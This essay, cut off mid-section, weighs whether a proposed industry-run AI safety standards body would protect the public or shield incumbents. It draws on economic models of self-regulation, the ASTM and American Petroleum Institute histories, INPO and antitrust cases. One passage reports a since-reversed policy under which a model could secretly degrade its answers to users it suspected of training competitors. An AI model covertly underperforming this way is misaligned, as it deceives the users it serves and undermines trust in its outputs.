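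Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises, but he isn't asking for an absence of rules. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that two days after the essay appeared, he said solutions would come from the public and government in consultation with industry. He also called it a red flag that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted looser antitrust restrictions for safety work. Lawmakers have also resisted that request, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

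A cartel is ordinarily an agreement between competitors to limit output or raise prices. A shared test for dangerous capabilities does not obviously do either, but an agreement to slow development comes closer. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* (October 2026) criticizes such an agreement, arguing that "pacing" would let unprofitable developers cut their spending without fear that more ambitious competitors would overtake them. The article cites Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists and suggests that open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, may be the real target of new regulation, but it offers no direct evidence of that motive. A badly fitted standard could still hurt these models unintentionally. A company that serves a model from its own computers can monitor users and withdraw the model, but a developer that has published the weights (the numbers that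 make up a trained model) cannot recall the copies.

Andy Konwinski, an advocate of open research, makes a broader argument that does not depend on bad motives. He takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but fears a "permissioned frontier" on which a handful of companies decide who may do advanced research. He cites an Anthropic policy, since reversed, that could secretly make a model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing system. In his view, safety comes from many people finding and correcting errors, so excluding researchers makes AI more dangerous as well as less competitive. He proposes a research commons with its own computing power and with public and philanthropic support. His essay is about access to models and computers, not standards bodies, but a standard that only large companies could meet would worsen the problem he describes.

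Consumer and digital rights groups mostly worry instead that companies will be too easy on themselves. Evan Greer, director of Fight for the Future, said in September 2026 that "We can't trust the AI industry to regulate itself", according to Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech*. Greer wanted Congress to act on the advice of independent experts and affected communities. A month earlier, JB Branch of Public Citizen demanded binding rules and independent oversight and accused the industry of fighting regulation for years, as Common Dreams reported in *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. A strict licensing law might please these groups but alarm Konwinski. Steele (2026) shares both concerns in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, wanting more regulation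 of AI but not a system that locks in a few incumbents at the public's expense.

### When safety really is expensive

Supporters of demanding standards can reply that safety may require large fixed costs. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous when a small company makes it, and it may cost just as much to test properly. According to The Straits Times, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued in July 2026 that a testing body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to hire good people and pay for computing power.

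The reply is a good one, and it shows that one cannot infer a protective motive from high costs alone. The economist Sam Peltzman, who broadly defends Stigler, notes that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his examples. American drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford more easily than small innovators, and the banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. Salop and colleagues likewise accept that a rule can both help consumers and enrich some producers. They found little decisive evidence that the pursuit of such profits was the only explanation for safety laws. Their own test is mainly useful for rejecting that explanation when a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring in monopoly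 profits.

But even when the tests are necessary, each firm need not pay for its own. In the worked example, the two developers spend $100 million between them. If a standards body collected that sum in proportion to revenue, each would pay just under $1 per subscription, and both models would go through the same tests. The large developer's bill would roughly double, to $99.5 million, so it might well object. Exempting firms whose models are too weak to pose the danger in question could also help.

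Hassabis proposed staffing the body with independent experts and open-source representatives, under government oversight, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. That would address part of Gomez's complaint about who participates, but it would not help a start-up that could not afford to take the tests, even if it agreed with all of them.

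## The view that outside enforcement decides which it is

People who hold a third view of standards bodies think the same committee members may write a demanding safety standard or an empty one, depending on what outsiders can do about an empty one. They start from a difference between safety standards and size standards. The American bed makers could keep to four sizes without penalties, but a firm can gain by skipping a safety precaution that its rivals pay for.

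The outside enforcer is usually a government, but an insurer might also work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that governments require frontier AI developers to carry insurance, preferably from an insurer that the developers own together. The insurer would set safety rules, and a developer could not escape them by resigning, because it would still need the insurance.

### Private rules with public penalties

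In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) called one version of the idea "enforced self-regulation". The government orders each firm to write its own rules. A regulator hears from public interest groups and then approves the rules or sends them back. The firm sets up a compliance group to inspect its operations, while government inspectors mainly check that the group is independent and tough. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the regulator. Failing to do so is a crime. A firm that violates its approved rules also breaks the law.

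Firms can often inspect themselves better than a government can. Braithwaite studied an Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, where three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. But a firm may still be unwilling to act on what it finds. Ayres and Braithwaite expected firms in purely voluntary schemes to ignore most recommendations that would cost them money in the long run.

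A safety framework is also a set of rules that a developer writes for itself. Under enforced self-regulation, a regulator would have to approve the framework and could prosecute the developer for breaking it.

Ayres and Braithwaite use the term coregulation for an arrangement in which an industry association writes the rules for all its members under government oversight. This is closer to what a standards consortium could become. Australian supermarkets, for example, negotiated a code on checkout scanners with a regulator and consumer groups. A customer who noticed a scanner charging the wrong price got the item free, so any shopper could enforce the code.

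Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that regulators start with persuasion and self-regulation and move step by step towards prosecution and direct control if firms abuse that freedom. They picture these steps as a pyramid because regulators should use the severe ones least. They also argue that the more severe the penalties at the top, the less often a regulator will need them.

Fear of punishment may not be enough to make self-regulation work. *Industry Self-Regulation* (Gunningham and Rees, 1997) suggests that economists largely ignored the subject because they study individuals more than groups. It examines several conditions that might make self-regulation work: an industry association that can mediate between firms and the state, a shared industrial morality, firms that build responsibility into their own organisations, and pressure from the state and other outsiders. An association whose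 members are ashamed to break its rules needs fewer penalties. But Gunningham and Sinclair, in *Designing Smart Regulation*, judged self-regulation unreliable when used alone, and credited even the success of the American nuclear operators' institute to the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

### A self-regulator that does just enough

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) presents a mathematical model of a self-regulator that investigates fraud. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) assigns numerical values to that model for a laboratory experiment. In the main version, a broker invests a customer's money, which returns 200 a quarter of the time and 20 otherwise. Only the broker sees the result, so a broker who receives 200 can report 20 and keep the other 180.

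The customer can keep the broker honest by paying a success fee whenever the broker reports 200. An investigator can also check some of the reports of 20 and take everything from a broker who lied. If nobody investigates, the fee has to be 180, as much as the broker could steal. If the chance of an investigation is *p*, the necessary fee falls to

180 × (1 − *p*)²

The square is there because these brokers dislike risk. The brokers' own organisation chooses *p*, and customers pay for the investigations. Some customers have better uses for their money and stay away if they expect to earn too little. The table gives the results for three choices of *p*, with payoffs in the experiment's units.

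| Chance of investigation | Success fee | Customers who invest | Brokers' payoff | Customers' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
| 32% | 83 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| 67% | 20 | 50% | 11 | 13 |

Without outside enforcement, the organisation chooses an investigation rate of 32 per cent, because too many customers would leave if it chose zero. No broker cheats in any of the three cases, since the fee always makes honesty worthwhile. Lax enforcement hurts customers because they have to pay a higher fee to keep brokers honest. Control over how often they are investigated is enough to give market power to brokers who otherwise compete with each other.

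Suppose a government can add its own investigations after seeing how many the organisation has chosen. The government wants only to benefit customers, but each of its investigations costs 40, while each of the organisation's costs 10. If the organisation chooses zero, the government investigates 67 per cent of the reports and the brokers get 8. If the organisation chooses 32 per cent, the government investigates another 32 per cent and the brokers get 10. If the organisation chooses 67 per cent, the government adds nothing and the brokers get 11. The brokers do best with 67 per cent, so the organisation chooses that, which DeMarzo and colleagues describe as "just enough to pre-empt any government enforcement". The customers' payoff rises from 7 to 13, although the government never investigates anyone.

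The organisation can enforce less when the government is weaker. In another version, each government investigation costs 55, and the government would investigate only 54 per cent of the reports on its own. The organisation then needs to investigate only that share, and the brokers' payoff rises to 14 while the customers' falls to 11.

Van Koten and Ortmann had 168 people in Prague play several versions of this game, as either the organisation or the government. By the last of the ten rounds, about 50 to 60 per cent of pairs were reaching the predicted result, compared with the 11 per cent expected from random choices in the main version. The people playing the government nearly always made their best reply, while those playing the organisation had more trouble thinking ahead. The experiment supports the model's reasoning, but it doesn't show whether a real government would step in, because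 the players could see everyone's payoffs and earned money by following them.

The model also leaves out two things that matter for AI. First, its brokers lose business if they are too lax, but a cyberattack victim who isn't a customer of an AI company has no business to withdraw. Without outside enforcement, an AI standards body might therefore enforce its rules even less than the brokers do. Second, the brokers' organisation can misbehave only by being lax, whereas a standards body can also write a standard to exclude rivals. Government enforcement makes such a standard more harmful. Copper producers, for example, would benefit if using plastic pipe became a crime. Outside enforcement is therefore a better remedy when a standards body shields its members from the law than when it shields them from rivals.

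### Conditions on the body itself

For this reason, people who want a government behind a standards body usually also want a say in how the body works. They ask for some or all of these features:

- An independent majority on the board, so that members cannot vote down every rule that costs them money. FINRA's public governors outnumber its industry representatives, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn of "composition drift", in which the public representatives' own conflicts of interest change the board's priorities.
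- Public minutes and votes, so that a company cannot praise a strict standard in public and weaken it in committee.
- Outside audit, so that companies do not certify themselves.
- Open membership, so that founders cannot write rules for rivals who have no vote. A large industry majority could still outvote everyone else, and *Healthy people and healthy profits?*, which draws on reviews of self-regulation in several industries, adds that no single party should have disproportionate power.
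- A government backstop, so that members cannot settle for lax enforcement and outsiders cannot ignore the standard. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a self-regulatory body can bind its members but cannot reach a company that never joined, or someone who adapts a model with published weights.
- A dated path from voluntary to mandatory rules, so that a trial period does not last for ever. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”*, a study of salt reduction programmes, recommends regular independent reviews against baseline data, which give a government evidence for stepping in when a voluntary scheme fails.

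Some of these features depend on others. An independent director who relies on the companies for all technical information may have little to vote on, so a majority of independent directors is more effective with an outside audit. A published date has little effect unless a government has the legal power to act when that date arrives.

### The argument over an AI standards body

Demis Hassabis called for a US-led standards body at the G7 summit in June 2026 and published a detailed proposal on 14 July. Between those dates, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that governments accept the idea, but include government and civil society in the process and make compliance enforceable. It cited the Financial Action Task Force, which can blacklist countries that neglect its standards on money laundering, and the Basel rules on bank capital,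 which national regulators enforce. These are good examples of enforced international standards, but public officials run the bodies that set them, so they are weaker evidence of whether a committee of companies would write demanding rules.

Brookings also wanted the standards to cover competition, including other developers' access to computing power. A body that enforced such a standard could make its largest members help their rivals, which would severely test its independence.

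Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations later in July, were more concerned with money and access. They would separate three jobs: defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, building the testing equipment, and evaluating the models. AI companies could pay for the equipment but should not pay for the definitions. Institutions with a record of public service would evaluate the models, perhaps with the research organisation RAND covering national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology covering civil rights.

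The three authors also want each developer to promise money and access to its models, including unreleased ones, for several years in a single agreement, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw one while still providing the other. Public interest groups and allied governments would have reserved seats. This plan addresses the fear that companies will pay for a lenient definition of safety, though somebody else has to supply the "neutral" money. Defining a test should at least cost much less than running it on every new model.

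Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and scientific director of the safety non-profit LawZero, objected that Hassabis's scheme would begin as voluntary. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Bengio understood the pragmatic case for this but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules, as well as independent audits. Hassabis had written that "formalisation could quickly follow" once the tests proved effective and robust, SiliconANGLE reported. This wording sets no date, and members who preferred the voluntary stage could prolong it by continuing to find faults in the tests.

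By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to launch SAFA without government oversight, according to The Information. SAFA would then lack the oversight that makes the brokers' organisation tighten its enforcement.

Bengio also co-wrote the most detailed proposal for audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Under this proposal, outside auditors would check developers' safety claims using confidential information, such as training records and interviews with staff. They would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm inside a laboratory without reaching customers. Their findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed, which could be within days.

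The proposal defines four levels of assurance. The first is roughly the best current practice, and auditors at this level still depend heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At the second level, auditors have more access and rely less on company statements, and the paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

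A developer that chooses and pays its auditor may look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues would therefore require standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Even after an honest audit, a developer faces no penalty unless a customer, insurer or regulator acts on a bad report, so they also want governments to require audits when buying AI systems.

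### If the backstop fails, or works too well

People who distrust regulators as much as companies may object to the model's assumption that the government cares only about customers. If Stigler was right that industries tend to gain control of their regulators, the brokers may have nothing to fear. A government can also lose interest in enforcement. According to Ayres and Braithwaite, enforcement actions by the US Environmental Protection Agency under the Clean Water Act had fallen by 1982 to 27 per cent of their 1977 peak, but by 1984 they were 30 per cent above that peak. A self-regulator doing just enough to keep the agency away could have relaxed in 1982. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, also looked like a doubtful threat in July 2026, when its director resigned after about three months, as Kahn reported.

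Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is to give public interest groups a formal part in regulation, which they call tripartism. In their plan for nursing homes, an elected residents' council with state-funded lawyers would join the negotiations after an inspection and could take enforcement action itself. Companies would then have to win over two watchdogs instead of one. Ayres and Braithwaite thought it unlikely that consumer representatives on a standards committee would have as much influence as the industry's engineers, but thought the representatives might at least raise the alarm.

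DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, found that a private body's investigations can displace the penalties customers impose by shunning firms with bad reputations, and can leave customers worse off. An AI standards body's seal of approval might have the same effect if buyers stopped making their own inquiries.

The opposite objection is that a government strong enough to intimidate a private standards body could do that body's work itself. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wants a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release. If such an agency existed, a private standards body might add only more procedure.

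In the brokers' example, the private organisation is still worth having. If the government does all the investigating, customers get 6 and brokers get 8, against 13 and 11 when the organisation does the same amount of investigating under threat. But this advantage comes entirely from the assumption that a government investigation costs four times as much. If the costs were equal, customers would do just as well without the organisation. Frontier developers probably know more than officials about how their own models work, but officials have secret intelligence about weapons and attackers. Nguyen and colleagues want a small group with security clearance to use that intelligence to improve the tests.

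## Whether technical work stays separate from lobbying: the American record

A regulator that takes technical advice from an industry body needs to know whether that body is also trying to influence its decisions. Since the 1890s, some American industries have left lobbying to a separate organisation, while others have let one association write standards and lobby with the same members' money.

### Steel makers and railways on one committee

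In 1878 Charles Dudley, a chemist at the Pennsylvania Railroad, reported that mild steel made longer-lasting rails than hard steel, and recommended a formula for the steel. Steel makers objected that it would raise their costs. They often told railways to take the rails on offer or go without, according to the history published by ASTM International. Dudley concluded that a good specification required both the makers' knowledge of how steel behaved in the mill and the railways' knowledge of how it behaved under a train. He proposed technical committees that included both groups.

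American engineers formed a section of the International Association for Testing Materials in 1898. William Webster, who chaired its steel committee, added many steel manufacturers in the hope that they would use the specifications. According to Yates and Murphy's *The Role of Firms in Industrial Standards Setting*, critics called the committee's specification too lenient and dismissed it as a "Manufacturers' Specification". Webster replied that the manufacturers came to meetings, while the other engineers on the committee were too busy. The international association, which wanted its committees evenly divided, objected to the additions. This quarrel and others led the Americans to break away in 1902 as the American Society for Testing Materials (ASTM), with Dudley as president.

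The new society nevertheless adopted a rule to balance its committees. By its own account, suppliers on a committee could not outnumber buyers or serve as chairmen. Yates and Murphy give a looser version, in which suppliers could not outnumber buyers and independent experts combined. A committee of ten steel makers, five railway engineers and five professors would satisfy the looser rule but break the stricter one. From 1908, a draft also needed a two-thirds majority in committee before it went to the annual meeting, where members could amend it before voting. The committee had to discuss negative votes but could overrule them for good cause.

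Robert Hunt, a member, recalled in 1909 that people had generally feared ASTM "would become a manufacturers' organization", and credited Dudley with winning the trust of both sides. Hunt was writing a tribute to Dudley, who had just died, so he was probably being generous. But the buyers were certainly strong enough to defend themselves. On the steel committee, the New York Central Railroad, General Electric and the US Navy faced U.S. Steel and Bethlehem. "Consumers" here meant large organisations that bought steel, and railway passengers had no seat.

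The balance rule probably discouraged lobbying as well, whether or not anyone intended it to. Steel makers had reason to want a high tariff on imported rails, and railways had reason to want a low one, since many had bought British rails because the American ones were so poor. A society that included both could hardly petition Congress about the tariff. Decades later, an American advisory committee on radio interference from engines was similarly divided. Its head wrote in 1979 that many of the representatives were "inherently hostile" and that meetings were sometimes tempestuous, but he was very pleased with the results. People who disagree this much can settle on a test method, but they would find it hard to run a joint political campaign.

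Some engineers preferred to rely on personal reputation. When the American Institute of Electrical Engineers debated a standards committee in 1898, Cary Hutchinson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted to exclude manufacturers' engineers because they would naturally favour their own firms. Arthur Kennelly, a consulting engineer, compared this to "playing Hamlet with Hamlet left out". Charles Steinmetz of General Electric argued that men of sufficient standing would be impartial whoever employed them. The institute sought both reputation and balance by appointing two professors, two General Electric engineers and two engineers from power companies. But experts who were also independent were already hard to find, and one of the professors, Francis Crocker, owned a company that made electrical machinery.

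### The American Engineering Standards Committee

By the First World War, several American societies were writing standards on the same subjects. AIME, the mining engineers' institute, explained in *American Engineering Standards Committee* (1919) that the war had made the resulting confusion obvious. ASTM and the societies of civil, mechanical, electrical and mining engineers founded the American Engineering Standards Committee (AESC) in 1918 to coordinate their work. They invited the federal departments of War, Navy and Commerce to join as founders.

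According to ANSI, the AESC began with an annual budget of $7,500 from its founders and one executive on loan from the mechanical engineers, so it had little capacity to lobby. *American engineering standards committee* (1920) describes a revised constitution that gave three seats to each of the five societies and three government departments. Government therefore held nine of the 24 seats and could learn the committee's views through its own representatives, without a lobbyist. The 1918 constitution had also required the committees that drafted standards to include producers, consumers and general interests, with no group in the majority.

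Trade associations soon joined this work, in keeping with Agnew's idea of industrial self-government. In November 1922 the AESC formed a committee on traffic-signal colours. Its 39 members came from trade associations, technical societies and public bodies, and elected Connecticut's highway commissioner as chairman, according to *American engineering standards committee* (1922). Many trade associations lobbied, so the AESC was working with organisations that had political aims, even if it had none itself.

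The engineers had another organisation for public affairs, the American Engineering Council. AIME's *America Engineering Council* (1921) reported that the council's executive board, meeting in Syracuse in February 1921, took up the question of an engineer on the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. Engineers who cared about a federal appointment could pursue it through the council without involving the AESC.

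The Council's president was Herbert Hoover, a mining engineer who became Secretary of Commerce the following month. Hoover wanted the government to help industries cooperate voluntarily instead of giving them orders, and his department's help with the bed makers' four sizes was typical. By 1929, according to a bulletin from the National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, the department sent each proposed programme of this kind to the entire industry by letter. It published and endorsed the programme only if manufacturers, distributors and users accounting for at least 80 per cent of the volume accepted it in writing.

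Counting acceptances by production volume favours large firms. Suppose four manufacturers make 85 per cent of an industry's shovels and 60 small firms make the rest. The four could deliver the manufacturers' acceptance even if all 60 small firms objected. Small firms had some protection because the department also wanted distributors and users to accept the programme, and because nobody had to follow it afterwards.

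Hoover's policy also made it harder to say where technical work ended and lobbying began. The American Marine Standards Committee, for example, worked closely with federal agencies and had government departments among its members, but was controlled by a board elected by and from its members. It had completed 102 standards by August 1929, according to NIST (1929). An association that worked with officials on the dimensions of ships' fittings could later bring up taxes or tariffs with officials it already knew. The officials had invited the contact and probably would not have thought of it as lobbying.

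In 1928 the AESC became the American Standards Association. The reorganisation "shifted its control from engineering to industrial leaders", according to Time, which still called the association "impartial and expert". Time gave the example of a proposed test for the tin that manufacturers added to silk stockings. Customers had no standard way to measure the tin, and a test would help honest manufacturers as well as their customers.

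Businessmen controlled the board, but that did not necessarily make the association a lobby. A later federal report in NIST's archive lists trade associations, technical societies and consumer groups among the association's members, and states that its "only activities relate directly to standardization". The association became ANSI in 1969.

### Engineering and publicity in the electricity industry

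The National Electric Light Association, the trade association of private electricity companies, combined technical work with lobbying. Its technical committees worked on matters such as meters and power lines. It also ran a publicity campaign against public ownership of electricity, supplying material to newspapers and schools and paying some professors. In 1928 the Senate directed the Federal Trade Commission to investigate.

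The engineers carried on as usual during the investigation. In December 1929, more than a year after it began, the journal of the AIEE (1929), the electrical engineers' institute, listed a meeting of the association's engineering section alongside meetings of the mechanical engineers and the mathematicians. Politics might not have come up at the meeting. The investigation concerned the industry's finances and publicity, and it does not prove that the engineers changed their technical work to suit the campaign.

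The engineering may still have helped the campaign by attracting members, as Olson's theory would predict. A company that joined this association for its technical committees also supported its publicity. Buyers in ASTM could have objected to a campaign that favoured the sellers, but a town that wanted its own power station could not object from within an association of private companies. The companies dissolved the association in 1933 and replaced it with the Edison Electric Institute.

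### The American Petroleum Institute and Deepwater Horizon

The American Petroleum Institute (API) presents standards as its original purpose. Its *Center for Offshore Safety now offering SEMS Certificates for Offshore Wind* (2023) describes API as "formed in 1919 as a standards-setting organization", with about 600 members and more than 800 standards. But *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents*, a chapter in a book edited by Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz (2023), reports that the founders wanted a trade association to promote the oil industry's interests. API created a standards department only in 1923 and published its first standard, on drill pipe threads, a year later.

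API's standards became the most widely used in the industry. A 2010 review of 14 national regulators' documents found 225 references to them. The US Department of the Interior, which oversees drilling in federal waters, turned many of the standards into regulations. API was therefore writing rules for the department while lobbying it about which rules to adopt.

API played both roles in a long dispute over safety management systems. These systems require a company to write down how it will identify hazards, control changes, maintain equipment and train its staff, and then to follow that plan. In 1991 the department's offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service, began a procedure to make them compulsory. API asked it to wait while API wrote a standard. The regulator agreed and took part in the drafting, and in 1993 API published the result as Recommended Practice 75, which was voluntary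 guidance.

The regulator tried again in 2006 and 2009. API replied that the industry had an admirable safety record, that flexible voluntary programmes suited companies better, and that a detailed written plan would not ensure better performance. The last point has some force, since a company can file an excellent plan and ignore it. But the regulator could have made API's own standard compulsory at any time since 1993.

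On 20 April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and released millions of barrels of oil. That October the government made safety management systems compulsory and based the rule on API's document.

President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate the spill. The commission's *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) acknowledged the long technical experience of the American Petroleum Institute (API), but concluded that API's role as the industry's "principal lobbyist and public policy advocate" compromised its ability to set reliable standards for drilling safety. API regularly resisted rules that regulators thought would make drilling safer, because the rules might raise costs. It also opposed changes to accident reporting that would have helped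 identify risks.

Industry officials told the commission that API's proposed safety standards increasingly represented the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could readily achieve, instead of the industry's best practice. Because the department relied on API, weak standards led to weak regulation. Before the accident, the federal government had no meaningful rules on testing the cement that seals a well or on the negative-pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure inside a well to check whether oil or gas leaks in. The cement in BP's well failed, and the crew misread that test.

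The commission's criticism contains two explanations that need different remedies. One is that lobbyists want weak standards to keep costs down. The other is that API works by consensus, which the commission also thought made it unsuited to lead a "safety revolution". Separating lobbying from technical work would not solve the second problem, because a standard that nearly all of 600 members must be willing to accept may well be undemanding even without lobbyists.

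API's upstream director, Erik Milito, accused the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident" (Van Ryan 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). The commission had wider evidence, including 79 reported losses of well control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009. From 2004 to 2009, workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. That comparison suggests a fault in American practice or regulation, but it does not show what part API played.

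Milito's complaint is nevertheless a good warning about case histories. API's dealings with the regulator from 1991 to 2009 are strong evidence that one body can write a safety standard and then fight to keep it voluntary, but case histories cannot establish how often this happens. Presidents appoint commissions after disasters, so associations that have the same two roles but uneventful records don't get the same scrutiny. We also cannot know what a separate body would have written in 1993.

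Comparing API's standards with each other partly avoids these difficulties, because the same lobbying organisation produced all of them. The National Academies' *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023) found that technical and equipment standards had long been a foundation of offshore safety, and that the equipment rarely failed when crews used and maintained it properly. The industry had been slower to apply modern safety concepts to what people do on a rig. The third edition of Recommended Practice 75 did not mention managing safeguards that depend on human action.

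One would expect this pattern if API's members cooperated readily on equipment, where a common standard also saves them money, and resisted standards that would let a regulator examine how they ran their operations. A more innocent explanation is that the strength of a steel valve is easier to specify than the judgement of a tired crew. Either way, the evidence counts against the idea that lobbying spoils everything a trade association writes.

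### The Center for Offshore Safety

The commission recommended an industry safety institute, separate from API, that would audit drilling companies using its own staff and experts on loan from the companies. The institute would adopt the best standards in the world, not only API's, though the commission was willing to begin with API's Recommended Practice 75. To make participation hard to refuse, the Interior Department would require companies taking new leases to join the institute or agree to audits, according to the National Academies' *Recommendations from Key Reports* (2023).

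In March 2011, two months after the commission reported, API responded by creating the Center for Offshore Safety inside its own services division. According to the chapter in Delimatsis and colleagues' book, API approves the Center's board members, charter and annual plans, and reviews everything the Center produces for members or the public. The board has up to 24 members, who come from oil producers, drilling contractors, service companies and industry associations, and none of them represent offshore workers.

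The new offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), came to depend on the Center. The first round of compulsory audits used such different methods and formats that BSEE often could not tell how well the companies' systems worked. From 2013 its rules required independent auditors accredited by an approved organisation. BSEE then recognised the Center as an accreditation body, and it was still the only one in 2021. API thus gained a part in supervising companies as well as in writing their rules.

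The auditing improved. In 2017 BSEE credited the Center with making reports more consistent, which let officials examine the findings in more depth. But the rules did not require auditors to be independent of the companies they audited, and the enforcement actions BSEE published mostly concerned missed deadlines and missing documents. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, warned in 2016 that without independent checks by BSEE the scheme could "devolve into ineffective industry self-regulation".

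In the same year the National Academies called for an independent safety organisation with no advocacy role (*Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization*, Oil & Gas Journal, 2016). According to WorkBoat, one way to create it was to make the Center independent of API and require every organisation in the offshore industry to join. This did not happen. By March 2021 the Center had 18 members, two fewer than in 2016, although about 60 operators and 17 drilling contractors worked in American waters. The members were presumably among the larger companies, because the National Academies found in 2023 that they represented more than 60 per cent of offshore operations.

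Later assessments have been more favorable to API. The National Academies listed the Center and the updating of more than 250 API standards among the "strong, positive improvements" since the accident, but found that the data were not yet mature enough to estimate the industry's overall risk of a catastrophe. In June 2025 the Chemical Safety Board voted 3–0 to accept the fourth edition of Recommended Practice 75 as an adequate response to its 2014 recommendation to API. *Board Action Report* (Messer, 2025) records the vote and high praise for the Center's work. The National Academies had judged the same edition still vague about human factors, and in 2023 the government had not yet put it into its regulations.

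So the Center seems to have done useful work under API's control. The available data do not show whether a separate institute would have done better or struggled to attract members.

### Funding, staff, board and access to government

The commission's model for a separate institute was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which American nuclear operators inspect one another. Comparing INPO with the older bodies helps show what the commission thought API lacked.

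| Body | Funding | Staff | Board or committee | Who speaks to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM, early 1900s | Members | Volunteers employed by companies and government | Suppliers could not outnumber buyers or chair committees | Government buyers had seats |
| AESC, around 1920 | Founding bodies | At first, one executive on loan | Three people from each society and department | Three departments had seats |
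| National Electric Light Association | Electricity companies | The association's employees and members' engineers | Electricity executives | The association |
| API | Oil and gas companies | Technical and policy staff | Oil and gas executives | API |
| Center for Offshore Safety | Oil and gas companies | A director appointed by API | Up to 24 industry representatives approved by API | The Center on audits, API on policy |
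| INPO | Electricity companies, by number of reactors | About 400, including 60 on loan | Mainly electricity company chief executives | INPO on plant safety, another association on policy |

Industry funds both INPO and API. Nuclear operators paid for INPO's entire 2010 budget of $99 million, and critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists asked whether this created a conflict of interest. The amount of funding may matter more than its source. INPO pays salaries that match the industry's, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect, whereas the AESC depended on one borrowed executive.

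INPO also has ties to the industry, since companies lend it inspectors. The Center's new director, Russell Holmes, was a former Coast Guard captain, which on paper is a more independent background. But OE Digital's *API Names Upstream Policy VP, and New Head* reports that API announced his appointment together with that of another API employee, Lem Smith, the new vice president of upstream policy, who had handled government relations for several oil companies.

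INPO's board consists mainly of the chief executives whose plants INPO inspects, so it might look worse than API's to someone worried about industry control. Outsiders had far more influence on ASTM's committees, which included railway and Navy engineers. The model the commission recommended would, on this point, fail several of the tests that advocates of public oversight propose for an AI standards body.

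The clearest difference is that API lobbies, while INPO leaves the nuclear industry's political work to another association, the Nuclear Energy Institute. INPO does meet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. Separating the two roles can matter even if the same companies pay for both associations. In 2009 API was telling the regulator that offshore companies had an admirable safety record. If API's standards staff had wanted to publish a demanding new standard, with a frank account of the accidents that made it necessary, they would have undermined that argument. INPO's inspectors can give a plant a bad grade without contradicting lobbyists who work for the same organization.

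The FMF's policy against lobbying makes it like INPO in this respect, but FMF members can still cite its documents in their own lobbying. API's conduct after 1993 suggests looking for a company that helps write a voluntary safety practice and then cites it as a reason not to require the same thing by law.

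## Whether standards committees shut out rivals

Weak safety standards like those of the American Petroleum Institute may save an industry money without hurting firms that want to enter it. The evidence that committees exclude competitors comes mostly from lawsuits under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Section 1 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a firm harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times its losses. Three of these suits reached the Supreme Court between 1961 and 1988.

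### A gas burner without a seal

Radiant Burners, an Illinois company, made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities, pipeline companies and makers of competing burners, tested burners in its own laboratories and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant sued, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961). Its complaint alleged that the tests had no objective standards and that its competitors influenced them. Radiant said it had submitted its burner twice without getting the seal, although the burner was safer and more efficient than some approved burners.

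Radiant alleged that two utilities refused to supply gas to burners without the seal, and few people will buy a burner if they can't get gas for it. If the utilities had supplied the gas, Radiant might have survived without the seal.

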